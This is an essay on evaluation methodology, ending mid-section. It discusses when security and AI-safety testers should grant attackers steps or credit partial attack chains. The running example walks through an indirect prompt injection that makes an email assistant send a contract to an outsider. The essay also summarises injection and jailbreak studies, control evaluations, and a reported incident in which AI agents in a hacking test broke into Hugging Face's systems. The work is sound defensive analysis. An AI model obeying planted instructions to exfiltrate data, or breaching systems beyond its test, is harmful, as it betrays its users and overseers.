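# When evaluators should credit partial attack chains instead of demanding end-to-end proof

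## Attack chains, granted steps and partial credit

An attack chain is the ordered series of steps that must all succeed for an attacker to reach a goal. Most serious attacks on computer systems are chains, as are most serious attacks that target or use AI systems. To find out how dangerous such an attack is, an evaluator can run an end-to-end test, in which the attacker must complete every step from a realistic start. But evaluators often test only part of the chain, or count progress that stopped short of the goal, and reason about the rest. This takes fewer resources and can teach more about a particular defence, but it leaves part of the chain unobserved, and evaluators disagree about how much such results are worth.

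In an invented case, a company gives its staff an email assistant, an AI model that can search a mailbox, read what it finds and send messages. An outsider wants a confidential contract in one employee's mailbox. The attack takes four steps.

1. The attacker plants malicious text. An ordinary-looking email arrives with instructions to the assistant buried in it, telling it to send the contract to an outside address.
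2. The assistant retrieves the text. Some days later the employee asks for a summary of recent messages about a supplier. The assistant's search picks out the planted email along with honest ones and copies it into the model's context, which is the text a model reads before it responds.
3. The assistant obeys the text, although the employee only wanted it summarised.
4. Data leaves. The assistant's message, with the contract attached, gets past whatever checks the company has on outgoing mail and reaches the attacker.

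Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that an AI system reads while working for someone else. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) cite a real incident, EchoLeak, in which a poisoned email drew out sensitive data without any direct interaction with the user. In their own staged attack, a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, and a single poisoned email made GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, send out the keys to remote machines in over 80% of trials.

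A barrier is a safeguard or obstacle meant to stop one step. A spam filter may catch the email on arrival, the model's developer may have trained it to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and the company may block mail to unknown addresses. The second step often has no barrier of its own, but the search still has to rank the planted email above many legitimate ones, and that alone can defeat a careless attacker.

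### Three practices that people confuse

An evaluator who grants a step assumes the attacker has completed it, in order to test the later ones. With the email assistant, evaluators usually grant planting and retrieval. They put the poisoned email directly into the model's context, instead of letting the system retrieve it, and watch what happens next. This kind of test is called a frozen-context test.

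The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a current example of a granted step. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, collected 85 records of agents working on coding and personal tasks. In each record, it chose a point where an outsider could reasonably have put text, inserted an attack there, and replayed the run on the new model from that point. The attack succeeded only if the model accomplished the objective Gray Swan had assigned, and every objective was small enough to complete in a single turn. A test like this on the email assistant would show whether the model obeys and tries to send the contract, but not whether the search would have found the email.

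Evaluators can also measure every step and then report one version of the result with a step granted. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), a study of attacks that plant false memories in AI agents, measures how often the planting works, how often the agent retrieves a planted memory, and how often it acts on a retrieved memory. The last two are conditional success rates, meaning they count only cases where the earlier steps succeeded. The study combines all three rates into an end-to-end estimate. It also gives a second estimate, labeled as excluding retrieval failures, so readers can see how much granting retrieval changes the result.

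With partial credit, unlike granted steps, the attacker starts from outside and gets no help. Suppose the email arrives, the search finds it, the assistant obeys, and a filter on outgoing mail blocks the message. An end-to-end test records a failure. An evaluator who gives partial credit records three completed steps out of four and counts them as evidence, even though the contract never left.

The case for partial credit is that a single pass-or-fail score throws information away. Yan gives the standard example in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, where two AI models both score zero at running unauthorised code on a target. One found and reproduced the vulnerability but could not build the exploit, while the other never found the vulnerability. Yan suggests replacing the single score with four levels: finding the vulnerability, reproducing it with an input that triggers it, exploiting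 it to run code, and achieving something an attacker would want, such as stealing data.

A granted step is one the attacker never had to perform, while a credited step is one the attacker performed without reaching the final goal. Some tests mix the two, which makes their results harder to interpret. Cybench, an early benchmark of hacking puzzles, has a mode that splits each puzzle into subtasks and guides the model through them. According to Yan, the best model without guidance (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) solved 17.5% of the puzzles, and the best model with guidance (o1-preview) completed 46.8% of the subtasks. The second figure counts progress on unfinished puzzles, and the model was also told which steps to take. The two figures also come from different models, both from 2024. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone how much of the gap is due to partial credit and how much to guidance.

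The third practice is to accept a reported weakness without a working exploit. Suppose a reviewer reads the email assistant's settings and notices that nothing limits the addresses it may write to. The reviewer reports that if anyone gets the assistant to obey planted text, it could email the contract to an outsider. No one has planted an email or run the model. If the company accepts the report and changes the setting, it has acted on an argument about step four without anyone having observed any of the steps. In Yan's scheme, the reviewer has reached the first level. Reaching the second would take an input that triggers the flaw, and a report without an exploit provides no evidence for the third or fourth.

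People mix these practices up because all of them can lead to the same claim, such as "an attacker can make the assistant leak contracts". The evaluator may have pasted the email in, run the full attack until a filter blocked it at the last step, or looked at a settings page and described a plausible attack without testing it. A company deciding what to fix first would want to know which of these happened.

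### Where the practices come from

The chain came into computer security from the armed forces. US military doctrine describes targeting as a "kill chain" of six stages (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and calls it a chain because a deficiency at any one stage interrupts the whole process. In 2011 three analysts at Lockheed Martin, the American defence manufacturer, applied the idea to break-ins. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divided an intrusion into seven phases:

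- reconnaissance, in which the intruder picks and researches a target
- weaponization, in which the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF
- delivery
- exploitation, when the code first runs
- installation of a lasting way in
- command and control, a channel through which the intruder steers the compromised machine
- actions on objectives, usually the theft of data

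The email assistant's chain is of the same kind but shorter. Planting corresponds to delivery, obeying to exploitation, and the loss of the contract to the final phase. Retrieval has no obvious counterpart among the seven phases.

Hutchins and his co-authors concluded from the model that defenders have more chances than they tend to think, because an intruder must get through every phase and "just one mitigation breaks the chain". They also held that a failed intrusion deserves as much study as a successful one, and gave an example. In December the defenders blocked the delivery of a malicious file and, in the process, uncovered a new exploit against which they had no defence. In March the same attackers returned with the same exploit and a new means of delivery that got past the earlier detection, but by then the defenders had a mitigation at a later phase, which stopped the attack. If they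 had recorded the December block as a success and looked no further, they might not have had that mitigation in place.

A kill chain that begins with reconnaissance fits an outsider, but it fits badly when the attacker is an employee or an intruder who got in unnoticed. Around the same time, security staff at large organisations began to plan for these cases. Microsoft dates its Assume Breach strategy to 2009. In December 2010 Debora Plunkett, head of the US National Security Agency's information assurance directorate, told a forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", as Fox News reported. The agency still takes this view, and the NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guidelines* assume that a breach is inevitable or has probably happened already.

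In this original sense, assume breach is a stance on where to spend money and whom to trust. Microsoft contrasts it with "prevent breach" work such as code review and threat modelling, and values it because it tests detection and response, which prevention work does not. It does not require granting the attacker a step. Microsoft's own red team, the employees who play the attacker, attacks live production systems without warning the engineers who run them.

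The practice of granting testers a step came with a commercial product, the assumed-breach assessment, which starts a test as if the attacker were already past an outer defence. Lang (2024), in *Assumed Breach*, explains that the testing firm TrustedSec came to sell it after companies installed much better software for spotting intruders on individual computers. Testers could still get in, but only slowly and quietly, and many clients could not pay for months of stealth. In an assumed-breach assessment, the client lets the testers in, and they spend their time on what follows entry. Medin (2022), in *Assumed Breach*, a talk for security staff, likewise argued from the client's side that a test should aim at the harm the business fears and not at "slow (and costly) initial access".

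Lang's list of services also shows that grants can differ a good deal. In two of TrustedSec's scenarios, an employee of the client plays the victim and lets the testers take control of a work computer. In one, the client approves the testers' software in advance so that the computer's security tools let it through, and the job takes at least two weeks. In the other, the testers must evade those tools, and the job takes at least three weeks. TrustedSec grants the employee's mistake in both scenarios, but the failure of the security tools only in the first. The handover state is the situation in which the tested part begins: the attacker's access and knowledge, the traces already left behind, and the remaining budget.

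AI safety researchers have adopted the same approach and taken it further. A control evaluation assumes that an AI system is hostile and tests whether the safeguards around it hold. For the email assistant, the evaluator would skip the poisoned email, assume that the assistant is trying to leak the contract, and ask whether the outgoing filter and the people reading the logs would stop it. These results often end up in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case that relies on a partial result also needs evidence about the steps that result left out.

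### Two opposite complaints

Critics say partial tests exaggerate danger by skipping the hard step. Chang and colleagues criticize earlier work on indirect prompt injection for this, since most of it assumed that the malicious text was already in the model's context. When they put ordinary malicious text into 11 standard document collections and asked natural questions, the search never retrieved it.

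In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss in another setting, online shopping, where a seller hides text in a product description so that an AI model will recommend the product. The strongest attacks in earlier studies succeeded around 80% of the time in frozen-context tests. Yin's team put the altered descriptions back into the catalogue and made the system search for them. For products that had ranked tenth before the attack, about a fifth of the attacked descriptions dropped out at retrieval because the added text made them a worse match for the shopper's query. The share that dropped out was about 40% for the crudest attack, a fixed command to disregard the task, and under a tenth for attacks that another AI model had written and refined.

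The complaint is sound, but how much it matters depends on the attacker. Once Chang and colleagues tuned their text for retrieval, the search returned it nearly every time. A frozen-context result probably overstates the danger from someone who pastes a stock phrase into an email, but it may be close to right for someone who optimizes the text for retrieval.

The opposite complaint is that end-to-end tests hide danger, because one unlucky or temporary failure reduces the whole score to zero. A recent example comes from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which published the results of simulated attacks on two organisations in August 2026. According to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026), three employees at one of them, a water utility, clicked malicious links. Security staff cut off the affected computers after about 10,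 two and 20 minutes, so an end-to-end test would have scored the attack as a failure.

CISA continued the test. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, quotes CISA as saying that the utility had "forced the red team into an assume breach model". The utility's IT staff ran the testers' software on a chosen internal machine, and from there the team took full control of the network's user accounts and gained access to every employee's mailbox. The team needed only plain-text passwords and accounts with excessive permissions, not an unknown software flaw. Those weaknesses had already existed behind a barrier that depended on people reacting within minutes.

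Both results are valid. The utility's staff did stop the intrusion, while at the other organisation, in government services, the attack continued undetected despite alerts. The granted step showed what an intruder would find if the staff were slower or the first click went unnoticed.

The same exercise also included an unfinished attack. The testers found a route towards the network that runs the utility's physical equipment and logged in to the machine that guards it. Their software could not run there because the machine had no outbound internet connection, and the security staff quarantined it. End-to-end scoring would give this attempt zero, but Paganini still reports it as a finding because the access path existed.

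## Start from the claim the test must support

How much of an attack chain a test must cover depends on the claim it is meant to support. The CISA testers' unfinished attempt on the water utility's equipment was good evidence that the utility should close the route they had found, but weak evidence that an intruder could interfere with the water supply.

### Danger claims and safety claims

A danger claim is that an attacker can achieve some harm, and a safety claim is that something stops the attacker. The two need different evidence because a chain fails as soon as one step fails. To show that an outsider can steal the contract through the email assistant, an evaluator has to show that all four steps work, since the fourth might never work even if the other three do. The evaluator can show that the theft cannot happen by showing that one barrier always holds, for example by assuming that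 planting, retrieval and obedience all succeed and testing only the outgoing filter.

Let p₁ to p₄ be the conditional success rates of the four steps. An attempt succeeds end to end with probability p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄, and because no rate can exceed 1, the product cannot exceed the smallest of them. If the filter lets through 2% of attempts, the whole attack works at most 2% of the time, even if every other step always succeeds. If an evaluator tests only the third step and finds that the assistant obeys planted text in 80% of trials, the success rate of the whole attack could be anywhere from zero to 80%.

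The ceiling is valid only if the grant gives the attacker at least what a real one would have. An attacker can do anything from a better position that they could do from a worse one, so a barrier that stops them under a generous grant will also stop them without it. An evaluator might grant too little by testing the filter with messages that attach the contract openly, when a real attacker would have written the planted text to get past the filter. The grant must also allow as many attempts as a real attacker could make. An attacker who can make 50 independent attempts against a filter that misses 2% of attacks has about a 64% chance of getting at least one through.

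When a barrier fails in a test that grants the attacker access to it, the evaluator has learned that the harm follows if an attacker gets that far. That finding may be worth acting on, but someone still has to show that attackers can reach the barrier.

A safety claim based on a barrier holds only if every attack route passes through that barrier. If the assistant can also create calendar invitations for outsiders, a perfect mail filter does not protect the contract. A single theft proves the danger claim, but failed attacks never quite prove the safety claim, because a better attacker might succeed. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on dangerous model abilities, similarly treats any one-time test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model can do. An evaluator who assumes the early steps succeed should probably use the saved effort to attack the remaining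 barrier harder.

### Four claims and what each needs

People use attack tests to support several more specific claims, and the costlier mistake is not the same for all of them.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|
| A given barrier holds | Determined attacks on that barrier, with every earlier step granted on terms at least as good as a real attacker's | Trusting a barrier that fails |
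| A defect should be fixed | A sound argument that the flaw exists and that an attacker could plausibly reach it | Usually leaving a real flaw open; the reverse if the repair is expensive or disruptive |
| A model has crossed a capability threshold | Whatever the wording of the threshold requires, which may be a whole attack or only some of its steps | Usually missing a crossing, because the model then goes without safeguards it needs |
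| Harm has a certain probability | A rate for every step, measured under matching conditions, or enough end-to-end trials | Depends on the decision; an underestimate if someone will use the figure to accept a risk |

The company with the email assistant needs only a few minutes to limit which addresses the assistant can write to, while proving the flaw could take a tester days, so the company should make the change on a plausible argument. It would reasonably want more proof if the repair meant switching the assistant off for a month.

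A claim about probability needs the most evidence. If evaluators grant the attacker two steps and the rest of the attack succeeds 80% of the time, that figure overstates the probability of a leak by an unknown amount, so it isn't much use even as a cautious estimate.

Capability thresholds are awkward because "this model can do X" is a danger claim, which calls for a demonstration, but developers use thresholds to decide when to take precautions. If they wait for a full demonstration, the precautions may come too late. OpenAI faced this problem in August 2026.

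### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's framework sets two levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, and in AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI has to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

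A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find and build, without human intervention, "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" across "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.) The second is that it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" given only a broad goal.

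Only the attack condition requires an end-to-end attack. A model could meet the exploit condition without being able to deliver its exploit to a victim or find anything worth stealing afterwards. But the exploit condition includes the word "many", so one working exploit, however complete, is not enough to establish it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from a few days of internal tests and some expert assessments, and it described no finished exploit. On that evidence, it isolated test environments, restricted network access, and paused internal Astra work that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. Under its framework,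 OpenAI is supposed to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the pause to an earlier incident that did not involve Astra, in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The pause is easily mistaken for a response to the Astra tests because OpenAI disclosed it alongside the news about Astra, on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

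OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September, in the same post. It cited benchmark results, including a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of exploit-writing, though it thought the model's earlier exposure to the flaws might have inflated that score. It also cited tests in which its own experts had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra found unknown flaws and completed a working exploit chain in each. The browser chain ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a file. The operating-system chain took Astra from an ordinary user's account to full control of the machine.

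The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published with the model's release on 3 September, describes the test conditions. The experts could supervise for safety but could not offer ideas. Astra had the targets' source code, web access and up to 64 copies of itself. Its browser exploit first succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the build lacked some of the public version's protections. The danger shown so far was therefore conditional on those protections being absent, an advantage nobody had intended to give Astra. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official stable release, and Astra did so in another 12 hours.

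These are complete exploit chains but not complete attacks. An attacker would still have to get a victim's browser to open the file, and would need to obtain an account before using the operating-system exploit. Assuming that these steps succeed doesn't weaken the case for the exploit condition, which is about making exploits, but it would weaken a case for the attack condition. OpenAI did not say which condition it thought Astra had met, but its plain-language summary of the finding closely follows the exploit condition.

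The evidence for "many" is weaker. OpenAI described complete attack chains against two hardened targets. Irregular, an outside security lab, also tested Astra on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that most of the medium and hard challenges remained unsolved. These failures don't refute OpenAI's results, since one success is enough to show that something is possible, but they do matter for judging how far those results generalize. OpenAI had to extrapolate from a few complete chains to a broad claim. Its framework allows this because threshold decisions are based on a holistic judgement of all the evidence as well as on test scores.

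Three months later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published stronger evidence on the attack condition. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that Astra took over a well-secured simulated company network in every completed run. The model's cyber safeguards were switched off in these tests, so the result does not show how Astra would perform with them on.

So OpenAI tightened security, paused work and delayed the release on incomplete evidence. It waited for full chains mostly just to make the formal designation. It restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before the designation, because the new safety and security requirements were in place.

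Releasing the model also required a claim that the safeguards would keep people from misusing these abilities. In testing this claim, OpenAI granted the attacker steps without requiring proof of them. It attacked the model with prompts designed to get past its refusals and left out the additional safeguards used in production. In the cybersecurity version of this test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% got past the model, but the danger they pose is conditional because a real attacker would still have to get past the production classifiers, which screen for misuse. The test therefore supports a claim that refusals improved, but it cannot by itself establish that the combined safeguards are sufficient.

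### The same reasoning in biology

OpenAI's biology results for Astra show both sides of the asymmetry. For the High level, which concerns helping novices with known threats, OpenAI tested skills that it believes novices lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. Astra passed the indicative score on three of four tests. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, while acknowledging that laboratory studies with real people might change that classification.

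One of those tests shows a generous grant on a small scale. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of them. OpenAI deliberately counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. If Astra had stayed below 80% even on that assumption, the result would have been evidence that it performed below expert level on the test.

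OpenAI used the reverse argument for the Critical level. It assumed that designing a new pathogen is a bottleneck and ran four tests related to biological design, most of which included a version of the model trained not to refuse. No result reached the indicative score. Because a chain fails if any necessary step fails, OpenAI concluded that Astra was not Critical.

This form of argument works only if every route to Critical requires the step. As worded, OpenAI's framework also counts a model as Critical in biology if it can complete the whole production cycle of an already regulated threat without human help, which does not require a new design. The tests are also proxies, and OpenAI says that choosing an indicative score was difficult for three of the four. They give some reason to doubt that Astra could help with new designs, but much less reason to rule out the other route.

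### Whether to act on partial evidence

The main argument for early precautions is that full evidence can take longer to gather than the risk takes to appear. A model that can break into hardened systems is dangerous inside the company training it, even before release. The delay can be worse in biology. When Anthropic (2026) revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so it put the safeguards in place without settling the question. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies some protections before a model reaches the thresholds in its own framework.

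One objection to this reasoning is that if every test result is only a lower bound, a developer can never rule anything out, and every strong model would deserve the strictest treatment. I think this is a good argument against treating "we cannot rule it out" as a complete justification, but not against early precautions themselves.

The remedy is to state in advance which result would lift the precaution. OpenAI published such cut-off scores for biology, but its August notice on cybersecurity included neither a score nor a cut-off.

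Early precautions differ in whom they burden. Isolating a test environment has little direct effect on outside users, so weak evidence can justify it. Critics of early precautions point first to false alarms, which fall on people doing legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many security staff were already seeing AI models refuse a large share of their requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for some work unrelated to security. Because refusals burden defenders considerably, a developer should want better evidence before refusing their requests, or give vetted defenders separate access, as OpenAI did.

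Delay has drawbacks too. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and reported that a significant number of research jobs were still on hold in mid-August. A developer that slows down may also fall behind one that doesn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that Anthropic had just insisted it had no need to slow down, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The delay in this case was modest. Astra was released 27 days after the August notice, and the Hugging Face incident caused some of the disruption in that period. A longer delay, or one repeated for every model, would be harder to defend on the same evidence.

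The objection that thresholds lose their meaning is harder to answer. If a company acts the same way whether a model has crossed a threshold or only might have, outsiders learn little from the crossing. Anthropic found that its own uncertainty gave it "a weak external case" for action by other companies and governments. News reports can also drop the distinction. Three days after OpenAI said that it could not rule out the Critical level, Axios wrote that Astra had "reached critical hacking abilities".

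Critics had questioned the strength of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before Astra existed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, argued that the framework was a weak commitment because its sections on safeguards generally set no level of assurance. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee* (2025), an academic analysis that compares what the policy permits with what it claims, concluded that managing AI risk takes stronger governance than industry self-regulation. The Astra case gives these critics some support. OpenAI continued smaller-scale work throughout August, and by the time it applied the Critical label it had already judged its safeguards sufficient for release, so the label never had to stop anything.

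A developer can meet part of this objection by treating "not ruled out" and "crossed" as separate findings, each with its own evidence and consequences. OpenAI kept the two separate in its announcements but attached most of the consequences to "not ruled out". This protected against discovering a crossing late, but it meant that a finding of "crossed" would add few further consequences.

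## Choose which step to give the attacker

An evaluator who knows which claim a test must support must then decide which steps to grant the attacker. A grant is unsound if it gives the attacker something as valuable as the final goal or skips the barrier under test. A grant that avoids both mistakes still needs a reason, usually that a determined attacker would get that far anyway, that the defender does not control the step, or that testing it live would take too long or do harm.

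### Is it worth less than the attacker's goal?

In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway*, Raymond Chen (2026) describes a vulnerability report that fails this question. Chen has worked on Windows at Microsoft for more than 30 years. The report warned that an attacker could switch off two Windows security features by editing certain settings. This was true, but only administrators can edit those settings, which exist to let them define the security policy. Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because it opens from the inside.

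The title comes from a scene in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. wiert.me's *No, You Are Not Getting a CVE for That* (2025) reproduces the scene. A character has thought of a way to escape, but it only works from the far side of a hatchway that has just sealed behind him. Chen has used the line for years, because people keep sending Microsoft reports of this kind.

An evaluator applies the test by comparing what the attacker could do before the demonstration with what they can do after it. If the two are the same, the demonstration has not revealed a weakness. On the same Microsoft blog in 2010, Chen discussed a report in which a program passed malicious code to a function, which ran it. Chen responded by deleting the function from the example and having the program run the malicious code directly, which showed that the attacker could already run code. Chen (2018) describes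 an even weaker report, whose finder assumed that a vulnerability existed and concluded that they had found one.

A report can fail this test and still lead to a repair. In a 2013 case on the Microsoft blog, anyone who put a file with a particular name in a particular folder could later force the computer to restart. Only administrators could write to that folder, so Chen did not count the problem as a vulnerability, but he thanked the finder and promised a fix.

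It can also be hard to tell where the attacker's power ends. A reader commenting on a 2019 Microsoft blog post noted that Windows normally refuses to run unsigned code in its kernel, the core of the operating system, and asked whether a way around this would count if it required administrator rights. The answer depends on whether Microsoft intends the restriction to hold even against administrators. If so, the restriction is a further barrier, and a tester can fairly start with administrator rights.

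With the email assistant, an evaluator who grants the attacker the employee's password also gives the attacker access to the contract, because the attacker can open the mailbox and read the contract there. Granting one planted email gives the attacker much less, because someone who can send mail to an employee cannot yet read any of the employee's mail.

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, makes the same distinction in its advice to AI agents that look for bugs. Its *Security for Agents* excludes any attack that assumes the attacker has administrator or physical access to the user's machine, or has already put files on it. But it allows an agent to start with control of a renderer, the part of the browser that processes web pages, because Chrome is designed to leave an attacker in that position with little power.

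### Is it separate from the barrier under test?

Chrome runs web pages in renderer processes and confines each process to a sandbox, which limits what it can do to the rest of the computer. An attacker who wants to take over a computer through a malicious page usually needs at least two steps: taking over the renderer, then escaping its sandbox.

Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* gives the attacker the first step by assuming they can run any code inside the renderer and send forged messages to more privileged parts of the browser. Even then, the attacker should not be able to read another site's cookies or passwords, fake the address bar, or turn on the microphone without the user's consent. Chromium treats any new hole in these protections as a security bug. The Chromium Blog (2012) was already inviting attacks that started from an assumed takeover of the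 renderer.

Chromium also lists the protections it has not finished, so testers can see what it does not claim to prevent. For example, a compromised renderer can still forge user clicks to open any number of pop-up windows. On Android, only some sites get their own renderer, so the separation between sites is weaker there.

Chromium does not extend this grant to DevTools, the panel that developers use to inspect a page. It assumes that DevTools is never compromised, because distrusting it would protect nothing. An attacker who controlled DevTools would already have the cookies and stored data of every site on the page, so a tester who started there would be on the wrong side of Chen's hatchway.

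Choosing what to grant the attacker takes more care when one barrier sits inside another. V8 is the part of Chrome that runs the JavaScript in web pages, and attackers often use bugs in V8 to take over a renderer. Its developers have built a second, smaller sandbox inside the renderer, around the memory where V8 keeps a page's data. In tests of this inner barrier, Chromium's *V8 Sandbox* lets the attacker change any memory inside the sandbox at any time and read memory outside it. The barrier fails if the attacker corrupts memory outside the sandbox.

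In April 2024, the V8 developers named three things that make a barrier testable: a clear statement of what the attacker can do, a way to imitate that attacker, and ideally an automatic way to tell when the barrier has failed. They provide all three for the V8 sandbox. A special version of V8 lets test code rewrite the sandbox's memory directly, so testers do not have to find a V8 bug first. A testing mode separates harmless crashes inside the sandbox from possible violations. The sandbox is designed only to prevent writes outside it, but the testing mode also flags outside reads because a flaw that allows a read may also allow a write.

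This grant exposes mistakes that would otherwise look harmless. The developers describe code that reserves space for a list using one stored number and fills the list using another. The second number should never exceed the first, so the code seems safe. But an attacker who can rewrite either number can make the code write past the end of the list, into memory outside the sandbox. Nearly all the violations discovered by April 2024 were simple errors like this, and existing programming safeguards can prevent or limit the harm from many of them.

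An attacker who can run any code in the renderer has already got past V8's inner sandbox. Evaluators can therefore fairly give the attacker a compromised renderer when testing the outer sandbox, but doing so would make a test of the inner one meaningless. Testing the email assistant's outgoing filter from an account that the filter exempts would be the same mistake.

### Would a patient or well-funded attacker get it anyway?

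Giving the attacker a step is easiest to justify when real attackers are known to complete it. The V8 developers reported that every Chrome exploit caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of these vulnerabilities were in V8. These figures show that real attackers can complete the granted step, but they don't give its success rate because they leave out failed attempts and attacks that nobody caught.

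In *Journey to Root, Episode I*, the security firm Calif describes a chain of five vulnerabilities it built in 2026, leading from V8 to the process that handles Chrome's graphics. The chain took three months of part-time work, most of it done with AI tools. A government or a large criminal group could easily put more work into one.

Calif's experience also shows that if evaluators refused to grant the attacker a step, anyone who found a hole in an outer barrier would first need a working attack on everything before it. It would take months to show again that someone can take over a renderer, which few people doubt, and the hole would stay open in the meantime.

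Which step to give the attacker depends on which attacker the claim is about. Three months of skilled work is a small obstacle to a spy agency but a large one to a casual attacker. If a company is worried only about casual attackers, granting a compromised renderer will make its security look worse than it is.

### Is it outside the defender's control?

Defenders often build one part of a system and do not control the rest. Cryptographers faced this problem with public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a secret key can decrypt it. The designer of an encryption scheme does not control the programs other people build with it, or what those programs reveal about the messages they decrypt.

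Cryptographers responded by letting the attacker have almost any message decrypted. In *Why Chosen Ciphertext Security Matters* (1998), Victor Shoup describes the resulting definition of security as a game.

1. The defender creates a pair of keys and publishes one of them.
2. The attacker submits any encrypted messages they like, and the defender decrypts them.
3. The attacker writes two new messages. The defender secretly flips a coin to pick one, encrypts it and hands over the result.
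4. The attacker may submit more encrypted messages for decryption, but not the one they have just received.
5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the defender picked.

A blind guess is right half the time. The scheme is secure if no attacker with feasible computing power can guess correctly with probability greater than ½ + ε, where ε is negligibly small. Cryptographers call this security against chosen-ciphertext attack. The rule in the fourth step stops the attacker from submitting the target message for decryption, which would reveal the answer without breaking the scheme.

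Shoup's survey talk *14 Years of Chosen Ciphertext Security* dates the main definitions to 1990 and 1991. For years afterwards, some people did not take them seriously. In a 1998 article, Shoup concedes that the definition "might seem like overkill" and says it was neglected because attacks of this kind seemed too hard to carry out and protection seemed to require too many resources. The concern about resources was reasonable at first, since by Shoup's estimate an early scheme that provably met the definition would have turned one short message into gigabytes of data.

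Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard* (1998) greatly weakened the complaint about realism. He noted that people often regarded such weaknesses as only theoretical, because the attacker seemed to need a device that returned complete decryptions, and he showed that an attacker could succeed with much less. In SSL, the protocol that then protected web connections, a server replied with an error if a decrypted message was badly formatted. Each reply revealed only whether the format was right, but an attacker could send many altered versions of an intercepted message and use the replies to narrow down its contents until one possibility remained. In Bleichenbacher's experiments, this took between 300,000 and two million messages, none of which completed a connection to the server.

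Bleichenbacher's experiments were a partial test. He ran the attack against a simulated server he had written, which was designed to leak the information the attack needed. Hal Finney checked three real servers and found that two leaked enough for the attack to work. The paper does not report a complete attack on a real server, but together the two results made a strong case that one was possible.

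Server programmers could have closed the leak, and Shoup acknowledges that minor changes to SSL would have been enough. But he points out that people would have made those changes only if they already suspected a weakness in the encryption. The repair proved unreliable even after the attack was famous. Two decades later, Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018) found in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)* that almost a third of the 100 top-ranked web domains were still vulnerable.

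The generous definition was useful because it covered leaks that nobody had thought of. A scheme that stays secure when the attacker can see whole decryptions also stays secure when the attacker learns only whether each message has the right format. Protection had also become practical by 1998. Shoup and Ronald Cramer had designed a scheme that met the definition and needed about twice the resources of a similar scheme that did not. If the only secure schemes had needed gigabytes per message, designers would have had a better argument for giving the attacker less.

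### Is it too slow, costly or harmful to test live?

European financial regulators have a formal procedure for granting steps to the attacker. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has provided for realistic attack tests on selected financial firms, according to a guide from the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025). The tests run on live systems, so a mistake could interrupt payments or expose customers' data. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, and the security staff have to respond as they would to a real attack.

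The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), a manual for such tests, sets aside at least 12 weeks for the attack itself. A real attacker may prepare for months and can ignore the law. Testers cannot bribe a clerk to describe the bank's internal network, and the ECB notes that this kind of knowledge is often the hardest to get by acceptable means.

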